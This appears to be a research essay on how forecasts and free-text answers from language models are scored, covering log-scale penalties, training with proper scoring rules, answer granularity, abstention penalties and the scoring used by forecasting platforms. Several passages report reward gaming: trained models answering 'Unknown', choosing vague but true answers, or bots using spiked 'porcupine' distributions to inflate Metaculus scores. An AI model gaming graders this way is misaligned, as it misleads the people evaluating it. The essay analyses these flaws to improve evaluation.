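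The score alone doesn't establish either conclusion, because it also depends on how far the true values fall outside the intervals that miss them. Suppose two models always give intervals whose top is four times the bottom. One has 75% coverage, and when it misses, the true value is beyond the nearer end of the interval by a factor of three, for an average score of 6.9. The other has 74% coverage and misses by a factor of two, for an average score of 5.0. Lower is better, so the second model scores better even though its intervals are no narrower. Reporting the penalties for width and for misses separately would show which conclusion is right.

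A few very large misses may account for much of the total. A forecaster whose intervals always contained the answer, but whose upper bound was always 1,000 times the lower bound, would score 6.9, better than GPT-5.4. If a model answers in single units when the question asks for millions, its bounds are wrong by a factor of a million and the penalty is about 276. Ten such unit errors in 1,000 questions would add 2.8 to the average. Qin and Andriushchenko don't say how common these errors were.

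Units might also help explain why models did worse on large quantities. Most had coverage above 80% when the answer was between 1 and 10, but below 65% when it was over 100,000, and several fell below 50%. Average scores for the largest quantities were above 10 for most models and reached 23.7 for Gemini 3 Pro. The log scale doesn't cause this, since an error by a factor of two counts the same at any size.

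Sorting questions by their outcomes causes some of it. Very large answers include more than their share of upward surprises, which even a calibrated forecaster would tend to miss. The effect is probably small here, because anyone can tell beforehand that a city's population will be larger than an inflation rate. The instructions already ask for the model's median, and sorting by that instead would avoid the problem.

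### What the log scale does to zeros, percentages and overshoots

An interval starting at zero gets an infinite penalty for width, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A forecast of a budget balance or a growth rate may have no score, because these can be negative and negative numbers have no real logarithm. Qin and Andriushchenko don't explain how they handled such answers.

*Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) discusses the usual remedies of removing these cases or adding a small constant to every number first. If a grader drops every question whose answer turns out to be zero, the forecaster does best to answer as if zero were impossible. If the grader adds a constant, its size affects the ranking. When the outcome is 0, "0 to 3" scores 1.4 with a constant of 1 and 5.7 with a constant of 0.01. Adding a constant also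 makes the score depend on the units again, so "4% to 5%" gets a different score from "0.04 to 0.05".

Even without zeros, the penalty for a percentage forecast depends on whether it is stated as an accuracy or an error rate. If a forecaster gives "95% to 98%" for an AI system's accuracy and the result is 99%, her penalty is 0.23. If she states the same forecast as an error rate of "2% to 5%", her penalty is 14.8. Qin and Andriushchenko suggest that models scored poorly on answers between 0 and 1 because proportions are hard for them, but the scale may be part of the reason, since it penalizes small absolute errors heavily near zero. For percentages, a grader could use the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), which treats a rate and its complement alike but still fails at exactly 0% and 100%.

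The log scale also penalizes a forecast less for being too high than for being too low by the same amount. If the answer is 100, "25 to 50" and "150 to 300" both miss by 50. The high interval scores better on the log scale (8.8 against 14.6, where lower is better), but the low one scores better on the ordinary scale (1,025 against 1,150). The choice of scale can change which of two flawed forecasters scores better. It gives an honest forecaster no reason to aim high, because her best report runs from her 5% quantile to her 95% quantile on either scale.

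When Bosse and colleagues scored COVID-19 forecasts from seven models across 32 European locations, switching to the log scale changed the average rankings and helped a model that tended to overshoot. The log scale penalized forecasts more for missing the start of a wave and less for missing its peak. They recommend using it alongside the ordinary scale. They also warn against taking the logarithm of the scores instead of the forecasts, because that makes the scoring rule improper. In their simulation, doing so ranked overconfident models first.

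### Two proper rules with opposite verdicts

The choice of scale and scoring rule can determine whether more capable models appear to forecast better or worse. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked 29 models to forecast quantities by giving five percentiles. Some questions were about simulated games of Freeciv, in which computer players build empires whose treasuries and territories can grow quickly and then collapse.

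They scored the same percentiles under two proper scoring rules, the Brier score and the CRPS. For the Brier score, they calculated the probability each forecast gave to the outcome exceeding a typical value. More capable models did better under the Brier score, with a rank correlation of +0.50 between capability and accuracy, but worse under the CRPS, with a correlation of −0.51.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the outcome is 100:

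| Forecast | Brier score for "more than 200" | CRPS | CRPS on a log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on 100, 10% on 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 9,999 | 0.09 |
| 300, certain | 1 | 200 | 1.10 |

Lower scores are better in every column. The first forecast is excellent except that it gives a 10% chance to an absurd value. That error barely raises the Brier score, but the ordinary CRPS adds a penalty for every unit between 100 and a million.

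More capable models tended to extend rapid growth further, which raised their upper percentiles and often made them more accurate. The 90th percentile should be above 90% of outcomes. On average, it was above only 61% in the longest-range game forecasts and 21% in forecasts of measles cases 16 weeks ahead, but more capable models came closer to 90%. When growth stopped, however, their forecasts could be far too high. Given figures from Brazil's hyperinflation of the 1980s, Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilize prices but still extended the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

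In simulated data with steady growth followed by a crash, more capable models did better under the CRPS too, so sudden falls alone don't explain the reversal. On a log scale the overshoots would count for far less, and the reversal might shrink or disappear, but Merrill and colleagues didn't test this. They regard the size of the overshoots as the failure a score should measure. That is right for a health agency that pays for every unused vaccine dose, but an agency that wants to know how fast an epidemic is growing has more reason to use a log scale.

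### Training one model under five rules

These tests used the scoring rule only to grade finished forecasts. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used the rule to train the forecaster. They trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B five times, starting from the same model each time and changing only the rule.

The questions had yes-or-no answers and were about news events, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a ceasefire by a given date. Turtel and colleagues used 7,076 questions for training and kept 965 for testing. They gave the model summaries of articles published before a cutoff date, and it wrote eight answers to each training question, each ending in a probability. The training program scored each answer against the real outcome, subtracted the average of the eight scores from each score, and adjusted the model to make the above-average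 answers more likely.

All five rules are strictly proper, but they emphasize different probabilities. Any such rule adds up the losses from many simple decisions, where the reader takes a precaution if the probability is above some threshold. The Brier score gives every threshold equal weight. The log score gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 100%, Beta(2,8) to low thresholds, and Beta(8,8) to thresholds near 50%. The fifth rule, the spherical score, divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²), where p is the forecast probability.

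The test results were:

| Training rule | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Calibration error | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 2,692 |
| No training | 0.1861 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 663 |

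Of the test events, 28.5% happened, and always forecasting that probability would give a Brier score of 0.204. The untrained model improved on that score by 0.018 and the Brier-trained model by 0.039, so training roughly doubled the improvement. The choice among the four best rules made much less difference than training did.

### Why the rule matters to a learner

A forecaster who already knows her probability should report it under any of these rules. A model in training doesn't have a settled belief to report. It learns from differences in reward among the answers it happened to write. Suppose the event happens. The extra reward for a better forecast is:

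| Rule | For saying 10% instead of 1% | For saying 60% instead of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 2.30 | 0.41 |
| Brier | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.00003 | 0.29 |

Under Beta(8,8), answers of 1% and 10% get almost the same score, so training gives the model little reason to choose one over the other. Only 27% of the training events happened, so low probabilities were appropriate for many questions. This may be why Beta(8,8) did worst, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Turtel and colleagues also used the same training settings for every rule, and some rules might have done better with different ones. They limited probabilities to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which capped the log penalty at about 6.9, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of the log score's unlimited penalties.

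Training a model on a scoring rule didn't reliably produce the best score on that rule. The Brier-trained model had the best Beta(8,8) and spherical scores, and the log-trained model had the best Beta(2,8) score. The model trained on Beta(8,8) did worse on that rule than any other trained model. A platform that grades by one rule therefore can't assume that developers should train on that rule.

The main comparison used one training run per scoring rule, which is too few to separate the top-scoring versions. When Turtel and colleagues trained the log and Brier versions three times each, the log versions had the better average Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662. The three Brier-trained versions' scores ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, a spread about nine times the gap between the log and Brier versions in the main comparison. The difference in calibration error was more consistent, with the log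 versions again lower, averaging 0.043 against 0.066.

The two training methods differed more consistently in a statistical model of the errors, which divides improvement into less bias, less random noise and more information about which events will happen. Brier training added more information, while log training reduced noise and bias more. This could matter in practice because users can reduce noise by asking the model several times and taking the median answer. With five answers, this improved the Brier-trained model's score from 0.1648 to 0.1610 and the log-trained model's from 0.1653 to 0.1627.

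But the Brier-trained model also wrote more than twice as much as the log-trained one, and the extra reasoning may have supplied the extra information. The Beta(8,8) results fit that explanation, since that model wrote the most and gained about as much information as the Brier-trained one. It did worst overall because its answers were noisier and training reduced its bias least. Comparing models at equal output lengths would help separate the effect of the rule from that of longer reasoning.

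Experiments like this can show that a rule is a poor choice for training, whatever measure the reader prefers. Brier training beat Beta(8,8) training under all five rules, by more than the usual variation between runs, although Beta(8,8) had only one run. These experiments can't show which rule a platform should use for grading, because the winner depends on the measure chosen. Similarly, Merrill and colleagues show that the Brier score and the CRPS lead to different conclusions, but which one a reader should follow depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

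Turtel and colleagues also fixed the claim that the model assigned a probability to. When a model also chooses its own answer, a proper scoring rule can reward it for choosing a bad one. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that training on the log or Brier score alone cut accuracy from 11% to almost zero, because a model gets a nearly perfect score if it gives a wrong answer and assigns that answer a probability near zero. Adding a reward for correct answers helps, but *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) shows that a less accurate answer can still earn a higher total reward under the log score, though not under the Brier score.

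## Tests of language models that choose how specific to be

A language model that answers in its own words also chooses how specific to be. For example, when asked who will be Ukraine's next prime minister, it can name someone or say "a Ukrainian politician". Whether the vaguer answer scores better depends on the scoring rule and on how strictly the grader compares answers.

### A Brier score for one answer in words

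Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained models on about 52,000 forecasting questions that another language model wrote from news articles. A typical question is who Ukraine's parliament will confirm as prime minister by 17 July 2025. The model gives one short answer and a probability q that the answer is right. It scores 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong, so higher scores are better. An answer given a probability of 0% scores 0 whether it is right or wrong.

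The formula adapts the Brier score summed over all possible answers. Nobody can list every possible answer to a question like this, so Chandak and colleagues assign a probability of zero to every answer the model didn't name, then add 1 to the result.

If the model really gives its answer a probability of p, its expected score is 2pq − q², which equals p² − (q − p)². The best q is therefore p, and the model then expects p². It should pick its most likely answer and state an honest probability. That is what a grader wants if all the answers are equally specific. If a vaguer answer also counts as correct, though, its higher p gives it a higher score. In the ten-year example, a grader who accepted ranges would give the forecaster these expected scores:

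| Report | Her probability | Free-text Brier score | With an extra point for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "2029" | 30% | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| "2028 to 2030" | 70% | 0.49 | 1.19 |
| "2028 to 2031" | 82% | 0.67 | 1.49 |
| "2028 to 2032" | 88% | 0.77 | 1.65 |
| "2027 to 2036" | 100% | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Allowing only one answer also discards information. If the forecaster could give her probability for every year, she would score 0.19 on average under the same Brier formula, about twice her score for answering "2029" at 30%. Chandak and colleagues say that a model should ideally report all its guesses, but leave that for later work.

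### Why a model learned to answer "Unknown"

Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with three different rewards and tested each version on 207 questions from July 2025. When they rewarded only correct answers, the model became so overconfident that its average Brier score was negative, worse than if it had assigned 0% to every answer. When they rewarded only the free-text Brier score, the model answered "Unknown" in about 40% of samples and assigned that answer a probability near zero. Adding a point for each correct answer reduced the share of these responses to about 4%. This combined reward also produced the highest accuracy, with a Brier score at least as good as that from training on the Brier score alone.

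In theory, "Unknown" never scores better than a guess with well-calibrated confidence. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average at a stated confidence of 10%, while "Unknown" at 0% earns nothing. But a little overconfidence can erase this small advantage. At a stated confidence of 25%, the same guess loses 0.0125 on average. With the extra point for a correct answer, even the overconfident guess earns 0.0875 on average.

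A lucky guess also gives the model little feedback. At a stated 5%, a right answer scores 0.0975 and a wrong one −0.0025, a difference of 0.1. The extra point for a correct answer raises the difference to 1.1. Like Turtel and colleagues' training, this method favours answers that score above average, so the extra point makes a correct long shot stand out eleven times as much. A model that has settled on "Unknown" never makes the guess, so it can't learn that the guess would have been right. Chandak and colleagues offer much the same explanation, and the drop from 40% to 4% fits it.

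The combined reward is still proper because the extra point depends on the answer and not on q. The best q is still p, and the expected reward becomes p + p². The free-text Brier score already equals one point for a correct answer minus the ordinary Brier penalty, so the combined reward counts correctness twice. The extra point discourages "Unknown" because "Unknown" never matches the right answer. It wouldn't discourage "2027 to 2036" if the grader accepted ranges as matches.

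### Fixing the grain and matching answers

Chandak and colleagues prevent vague answers through the design of the questions instead of the scoring. Each question states what kind of answer it accepts, such as a person's full name. Questions about dates must specify whether the answer should be a year, a month or a day. Answers are usually one to three words, and a second model removes questions that could have several correct answers.

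Another language model then checks whether the forecast means the same as the recorded answer. It should accept "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" for "Geoffrey Hinton", but its instructions require a strict match except for capital letters and common aliases, so it should reject a vague answer such as "a Ukrainian politician". A model in training might learn to exploit the checker's mistakes, so Chandak and colleagues used one checker for training and a different one for testing. The two agreed on about 97% of answers, and human reviewers agreed with them more than 95% of the time. These figures come from ordinary answers, so they don't show how often the checkers would accept a deliberately vague one.

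When a question fixes how specific the answer must be, a model can't show partial knowledge. For example, one question asks in which month of 2025 a Marvel film will come out. A model that is sure of a summer release but unsure of the month can only answer something like "July, 33%". The reader can't tell whether the model assigns the remaining probability to June and August or to December.

### Accepting answers at several levels

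Other researchers have let models choose how specific to be when answering questions about established facts rather than making forecasts. The answer already exists, often in the model's training text, so a vague answer may reflect poor recall rather than an uncertain future. The grader still has to decide how much credit to give "1961" when the full answer is 4 August 1961.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, built GRANOLA-EQ, a set of about 12,000 questions, each with several correct answers ranging from fine to coarse. For Fiona Lewis's birthplace, the answers are "Westcliff-on-Sea", "Essex" and "England". Their accuracy score gives full credit for a match at any level, so it favours the coarsest answers. Their informativeness score gives 1 for a match at the finest level and multiplies the credit by a constant fraction for each coarser level. Errors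 and "I don't know" both get zero.

If each step to a coarser answer halves the credit, a model should take that step only when the coarser answer is more than twice as likely to be right. But the reduction is the same for every step, even though going from "Elmer Rice" to "an American playwright" loses far more information than going from "Westcliff-on-Sea" to "Essex". And because wrong answers aren't penalized, a model should always guess.

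Yona and colleagues call an answer trivial if someone could give it without knowing whom or what the question is about, such as "Earth" for a birthplace. When they checked a sample from the lists by hand, they judged about 6% of the answers trivial, including "a music label" as the answer to which music label represents a singer. They also warn that coarse answers are easier to guess. For example, someone who has never heard of a person with a Russian-sounding name can still guess "Russia".

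Researchers tested PaLM 2, a Google model, with a method that draws several answers from the model and then asks it for what they have in common. For example, if the answers are full dates that disagree on the day but share a year, the final answer is just the year. With the medium-sized version of the model, this method cut errors from 50% to about 36%. Telling the model that it could say "I don't know" reduced errors about as much, but left 20% of questions unanswered, compared with 7% for the first method.

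### Measuring information on a log scale

Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, measure how much an answer narrows things down instead of counting levels. For dates, they start from a range of 1,000 years and treat a single day as the finest answer. A correct answer of width w years scores

ln(1,000 ÷ w) ÷ ln(1,000 ÷ (1/365)).

This is Carnap and Bar-Hillel's information measure with equal weight on every day, rescaled so that an exact date earns 1. An error scores −1 and "I don't know" scores 0:

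| Answer | Calculation | Score if right | Confidence needed to beat "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A day | 12.81 ÷ 12.81 | 1.00 | 50% |
| A year | 6.91 ÷ 12.81 | 0.54 | 65% |
| A century | 2.30 ÷ 12.81 | 0.18 | 85% |

The last column is 1 ÷ (1 + the score if right). A vague answer requires more confidence because it gains fewer points when right but loses just as many when wrong. A model that is 80% sure of the century and knows nothing more should therefore say "I don't know", even though many readers would rather be told the century.

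To teach models to choose how specific to be, Ellinger and Groh asked each one the same question 20 times and found the most specific answer that at least 16 of the replies supported. They then trained the model to give that answer, or to answer "I don't know" if the replies had too little in common. Before training, Google's Gemma 4 gave the film director David Lean's date of death as 20 April 1991. Afterwards it gave April 1991, which is right (he died on 16 April), so its score on the question rose from −1 to 0.73. The method can't correct an error that the model makes consistently. All 20 of Gemma's replies put the chemist Harold Urey's birth in 1898, five years too late, and the trained model repeated the mistake.

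A model could also raise its score by being equally vague about everything. Ellinger and Groh therefore compared training with the best fixed level, which reduces all of the untrained model's more specific answers to one level, such as the year. They picked the level that gave the best score on the test itself, an advantage that nobody would have in practice. The average scores, multiplied by 100, were:

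| Model | Dates: untrained | Dates: best fixed level | Dates: trained | Places: untrained | Places: best fixed level | Places: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 (1.2B) | −73.5 | 3.4 | 3.5 | −34.1 | −7.8 | 9.5 |
| Ministral 3 (3B) | −23.8 | 15.0 | 29.6 | −12.0 | −4.0 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5 (9B) | 20.0 | 29.3 | 37.5 | −19.3 | −7.8 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | −2.6 | 29.9 | 15.5 | 19.2 | 19.2 | 16.5 |

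Six of the eight untrained results were below 0, the score a model would get by always saying "I don't know". After training, the three smaller models beat the best fixed level in all six comparisons, but only three of those leads were large enough to rule out chance. Gemma did clearly worse than the fixed level on dates.

The LFM2.5 results on dates show that accuracy can be misleading when answers differ in how specific they are. Among fixed levels of specificity, the model scored best when it always gave the century, and it was right 87% of the time. The trained model was right 56% of the time but scored about the same, because its correct answers were more specific.

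The benefit of training also depends heavily on the penalty for errors. If errors had scored 0 instead of −1, training would have lowered all four models' scores on places. Ministral's score would have fallen from 43.9 to 11.1, because the trained model gave up many correct answers to avoid wrong ones.

### Answers such as "an author"

Many questions have no natural scale like days and years. For these, Ellinger and Groh compared answers in pairs, using GRANOLA-EQ questions about authors, spouses, owners and record labels. They ranked a correct answer above "I don't know", and "I don't know" above a wrong answer. If both answers were correct, they ranked the more specific one higher. When asked who wrote the *Henriade*, LFM2.5 answered "Jean Racine" before training and "a French author" afterwards. The second answer ranks higher because it is correct, since the author was Voltaire.

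This rule makes empty answers hard to beat. Ellinger and Groh compared four models with a fixed reply for each type of question, such as "an author" or, for questions about a spouse, "someone". The fixed reply won more often than it lost against every model, before and after training.

Training raised Qwen3.5's share of correct answers from 20% to 53%, but the share that were both correct and more specific than the fixed reply rose only from 20% to 33%. Most of the improvement came from answers no more specific than "an author". Such answers made up only 2% to 5% of the total for each of the other three models.

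The judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, accepted these answers because Ellinger and Groh had told it to mark a true category as correct "even if it adds no distinguishing information". Its verdicts on correctness matched a human reviewer's on 93% of 96 answers. It was harder to compare how specific two answers were. Two people working separately agreed on only 68% of pairs, and the judge matched the verdict they later agreed on for 74%. A language model judge is therefore more reliable for deciding whether a vague answer is true than for deciding how much credit it deserves.

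Ellinger and Groh tested the four models on three sets of questions. In all twelve combinations, training made answers coarser more often where the untrained model had been less confident, which suggests that the trained models weren't simply vaguer about everything.

### Penalties for errors and credit for abstaining

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that ordinary tests encourage models to guess when they are unsure. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined mark each answer simply as right or wrong and give "I don't know" the same zero as an error, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. They propose stating a confidence target t in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error loses t/(1 − t) points, which is 1 point for a target of 50% and 9 points for a target of 90%. A guess with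 probability p of being correct then has a positive expected score only if p is above t.

Kalai and colleagues want models to give the most useful answer that meets a confidence threshold, t. Ackerman and Goldsmith found that people choose how specific to be in roughly this way. But the score Kalai and colleagues propose gives every correct answer the same point, so it doesn't reward usefulness. Suppose t is 90% and a model is 92% sure that someone's birthday is 30 September. If "sometime in autumn" also counts as correct, the model will score better on average by giving that answer. If only the exact day counts, a model that is sure of autumn but less than 90% sure of the day should say "I don't know", and the reader won't learn the season either.

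Telling models the penalty for a wrong answer may not change how they answer. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told eleven leading models of the time that they would lose between 1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically said "I don't know" less than 1% of the time, even though more than 10% of their answers were wrong.

Mohamadi and colleagues added a penalty for wrong answers to training, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and an error scores −λ, so a model should answer only if its confidence is above λ/(1 + λ). They trained a small model on logic puzzles in which each person either always lies or always tells the truth. With no penalty, about 15% of its answers were wrong. With penalties of 1 to 5 points, errors fell below 2%, and the model declined to answer 5–10% of the easy puzzles and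 60–95% of the hard ones.

When trained with a 20-point penalty, the model stopped answering and scored 0. The version trained with a 10-point penalty averaged 0.56 under the same 20-point rule. As with "Unknown", training had led the model to a safe strategy that scored lower than another it could have learned.

On competition mathematics, a larger model's errors fell from 11.4% to 2.75% as the penalty rose from 0 to 10, but at a penalty of 10 it declined 34% of the problems. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model to adjust to whatever penalty the question stated. Its rate of "I don't know" answers varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points across models trained separately for each penalty. The kind of model Kalai and colleagues hope for, which suits every confidence target, may therefore be hard to train.

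These puzzles and problems each accept only one level of detail, so the only way to be less specific is to decline. When a model can also give a coarser answer, the penalty for errors and the credit for information have to work together. Suppose a model is 50% sure of the day someone was born, 90% sure of the year and 99% sure of the century. If the grader accepts true answers at all three levels, the expected scores are:

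| Scoring rule | Day | Year | Century | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point if right | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 | Century |
| Free-text Brier score | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.98 | Century |
| 1 point if right, −9 if wrong | −4.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 | Century |
| Credit halves at each level, errors cost nothing | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.25 | Day |
| Log scale, errors cost nothing | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.18 | Day |
| Log scale, −1 if wrong | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.17 | Year |

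A model with these beliefs does best to name only the century if the scoring rule just penalises errors, and to risk guessing the day if the rule just rewards information. Ellinger and Groh's rule does both, which makes the year the best answer.

Their rule would also work reasonably well for forecasts in words. In the ten-year example, with the ten years as the starting range and a single year as the finest answer, the forecaster's expected score is −0.40 for "2029", 0.07 for "2028 to 2030", and about 0.15 for either "2028 to 2031" or "2028 to 2032". Someone who gives every year 10% loses on average by ruling out any years, but Hempel's rule and Dorst and Mandelkern's both reward doing so.

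But the grader still has to choose the starting range. Ellinger and Groh use 1,000 years for everyone, so answering "the twentieth century" when asked when Judy Garland was born earns 0.18, although anyone who knows she was a film star could give that answer. A grader who started from 1,000 years would give credit just as easily to a forecast that some AI milestone will arrive "this century".

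## How forecasting platforms score coarse and sharp forecasts

Forecasting platforms mostly fix the possible answers in advance and ask for probabilities instead of grading answers in words, so the question writer helps decide how precise a forecast can be. Metaculus lets forecasters choose how wide or narrow to make a distribution over dates or numbers. ForecastBench and Prophet Arena, two tests of AI forecasters, were built on yes/no questions, where the question writer sets the level of precision.

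### How Metaculus scores a distribution

On a question about a date or a number, a forecaster submits a probability density, a curve that is high where she thinks the outcome is likely. Metaculus measures the curve's height on a scale where a flat forecast over the whole range has height 1. If she spreads all her probability evenly over one tenth of the range, the height there is 10. Her score depends on the logarithm of the height at the actual outcome.

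Metaculus adds 0.01 to a forecast's probability density everywhere and caps the density at about 35. Its Baseline score gives a flat forecast zero and ranges from −230 to +183 on continuous questions. These limits fit a score of roughly 50 × ln(density at the outcome), which gives −230 for a density of 0.01 and +178 for a density of 35.

On a question about the ten years from 2027 to 2036, with no outcome possible outside them, "2029, certain" would therefore earn about +115 if right and −230 if wrong. A forecaster should make such a claim only if she is at least two-thirds sure of it, and even then she would do better to report her real probabilities. With the beliefs from the ten-year example, she can expect:

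| Report, with all probability spread evenly over the years named | Score if right | Score if wrong | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "2029" | +115 | −230 | −127 |
| "2028 to 2030" | +60 | −230 | −27 |
| "2028 to 2031" | +46 | −230 | −4 |
| "2028 to 2032" | +35 | −230 | +3 |
| "2027 to 2036" | 0 | cannot be wrong | 0 |

If the forecaster reports her probability for every year, her expected score is +22. She scores +55 if the milestone arrives in 2029 and −80 if it arrives in 2036. If she instead spreads her probability evenly over a range of years and gives no probability to any other year, she scores little or nothing on average, even with the best choice of range.

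The log score does not account for how far a forecast missed, which many users found counterintuitive when Metaculus surveyed them. Metaculus considered a distance-sensitive score, but it is more complex, and many people find its results odd when a forecast has two peaks. Survey respondents had no clear preference, so Metaculus kept the log score.

### The range decides what counts as informative

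Suppose the question had covered 2027 to 2046, and everyone agreed that the last ten years were almost impossible. A flat forecast would be half as high, so the same beliefs would produce a curve twice as high relative to it, and every Baseline score would rise by 50 × ln 2, or about 35 points. The forecaster would expect +56 instead of +22 without knowing anything more. Someone who spread her probability evenly over the first ten years would go from 0 to +35. Adding almost impossible years inflated the content measures in the same way.

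The range also limits how precise a forecast can be. With a maximum height of 35, a forecaster must spread her probability over at least one thirty-fifth of the range, which is about three and a half months on a ten-year question and almost three years on a hundred-year one. On the longer question, a forecaster who knew the exact year could not put all her probability on it. If the outcome falls outside the range, Metaculus scores only the total probability she put beyond that end, so where the range ends in 2036, a forecast of "just after 2036" earns no more than "some time after 2036".

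The number of points awarded for precision also depends on the type of question. A correct forecast made with certainty earns about 100 Baseline points on both a yes/no question and a question with eight options, though in the second case it rules out seven options rather than one. Correctly ruling out half of eight equally likely options earns 33 points, and correctly ruling out half of a continuous range earns 35. A forecaster's Baseline total therefore depends partly on the types of question they answer.

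### Comparing forecasters with each other

Metaculus's Peer score is a forecaster's log score minus the average log score of everyone else on the question. Doubling the question's range raises every log score by the same amount, so it doesn't inflate Peer scores. The Peer scores on each question add up to zero.

In the ten-year example, the forecaster's beliefs differ only slightly from the crowd's. If all her rivals post the crowd's probabilities, she can expect a Peer score of about +2.3, compared with a Baseline score of +22. Most of her Baseline score rewards what everyone already knew.

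Metaculus's main site averages scores over the life of a question, so a forecaster gains by answering early and updating. But averaging could also reward exaggeration on questions such as whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, which can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only at the end. If the average stopped when the question resolved, a forecaster could start near 100% and lower her forecast later. An early landing would give her an excellent average, while without one her early exaggeration would make up only part of a long record. Metaculus prevents this by including the time between an early resolution and the scheduled close in the average, with a score of zero. As a result, someone who correctly predicts an early event may get a surprisingly small score.

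Metaculus also runs FutureEval, a series of tournaments for AI bots. The summer 2026 contest used yes/no, multiple-choice, numeric and discrete questions, as Metaculus (2026) announced beforehand. Discrete questions have a limited list of numerical answers, such as whole numbers. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the scoring of the previous contest, in which 173 bots faced 297 scored questions, each open for 90 minutes. Metaculus took each bot's Peer score when each question closed and ranked bots by their totals.

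Some bots found a way to look sharper on numeric questions without forecasting better. When the answer must be a whole number, such as how many aircraft Airbus will deliver in a month, a bot can put all its probability in narrow spikes at the whole numbers. If the spikes cover a quarter of the range, the curve is four times as high at the outcome as a smooth curve would be, which adds about 69 points. The bot gains these points only for showing that the answer is a whole number, which the reader already knew. Metaculus calls the spiked curve a "porcupine distribution" and converts such questions to the discrete type when it finds them. Human forecasters draw their curves on a screen, so they could not easily have done the same.

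### Benchmarks with only yes/no questions

Each round of ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, has 500 yes/no questions. Half come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, and the other half from templates applied to data series. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, gives the example of whether a measure of expected US inflation will rise over a year. A model that predicts a tiny rise and one that predicts a huge rise may both give a probability of 90%, and the benchmark cannot distinguish them. As of July 2026, the institute planned to add questions about quantiles that autumn, according to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The answers would show how wide a range each model considers likely.

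Prophet Arena takes its questions from the prediction market Kalshi. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) tested models on 1,367 events divided into 72,136 yes/no markets. For example, "who will win the basketball championship?" becomes a separate yes/no question for each team. A model gives a probability for each team, and Prophet Arena averages the Brier penalties within the event.

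How the question writer divides an event into questions can change the score more than the forecaster's skill does. In the ten-year example, if the only question is whether the milestone will arrive by the end of 2029, the forecaster says 54% and expects a Brier penalty of 0.25. If the writer asks about each of the ten years separately, the same beliefs give an expected average penalty of 0.08. Adding ten impossible years would halve that average. The penalty falls because the extra questions are easy and count as much in the average as the hard ones.

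Other platforms divide a quantity into ordered ranges. One question in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* has a range from $1.4 billion to just under $1.6 billion and another for everything from $1.6 billion up. A forecaster can show uncertainty by spreading her probability over the ranges, but she can't say where in a range she expects the outcome to fall. Outcomes of $1.6 billion and $16 billion count the same because both fall in the top range. The ranked probability score suits such ranges better than the ordinary Brier score because it gives credit for near misses.

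### Adjusting for difficulty

Once forecasters answer different questions, a grader has to separate skill from luck in the questions they faced. The platforms do this differently:

| Platform | Answers accepted | Who chooses the grain | Main score | Adjustment for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Yes/no, multiple choice, distributions over numbers and dates | The forecaster, within the range, for numbers and dates | Baseline and Peer scores | Peer score subtracts the other forecasters' average |
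| FutureEval | Yes/no, multiple choice, numeric, discrete | The forecaster, within the range, for numbers | Peer score when the question closes | Same |
| ForecastBench (mid-2026) | Yes/no | The question writer | Brier Index | Subtracts the market's penalty or an estimate of difficulty |
| Prophet Arena (2025) | Yes/no | The question writer | Brier score, calibration error and betting return | Reports the market's own score for comparison |

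On questions taken from markets, ForecastBench's main leaderboard subtracts the market's Brier penalty from the forecaster's. If the market's forecast was 80%, a model's was 90% and the event happened, the model's adjusted penalty is 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03. Questions generated from data have no market price, so a statistical model estimates their difficulty from how forecasters did on them.

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) objects that comparing newer AI systems with human superforecasters relies on extrapolation, because the humans answered their questions in mid-2024 and the newer systems answer different ones. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but the point is sound. Bastani and colleagues had already acknowledged that GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters answered no questions in common.

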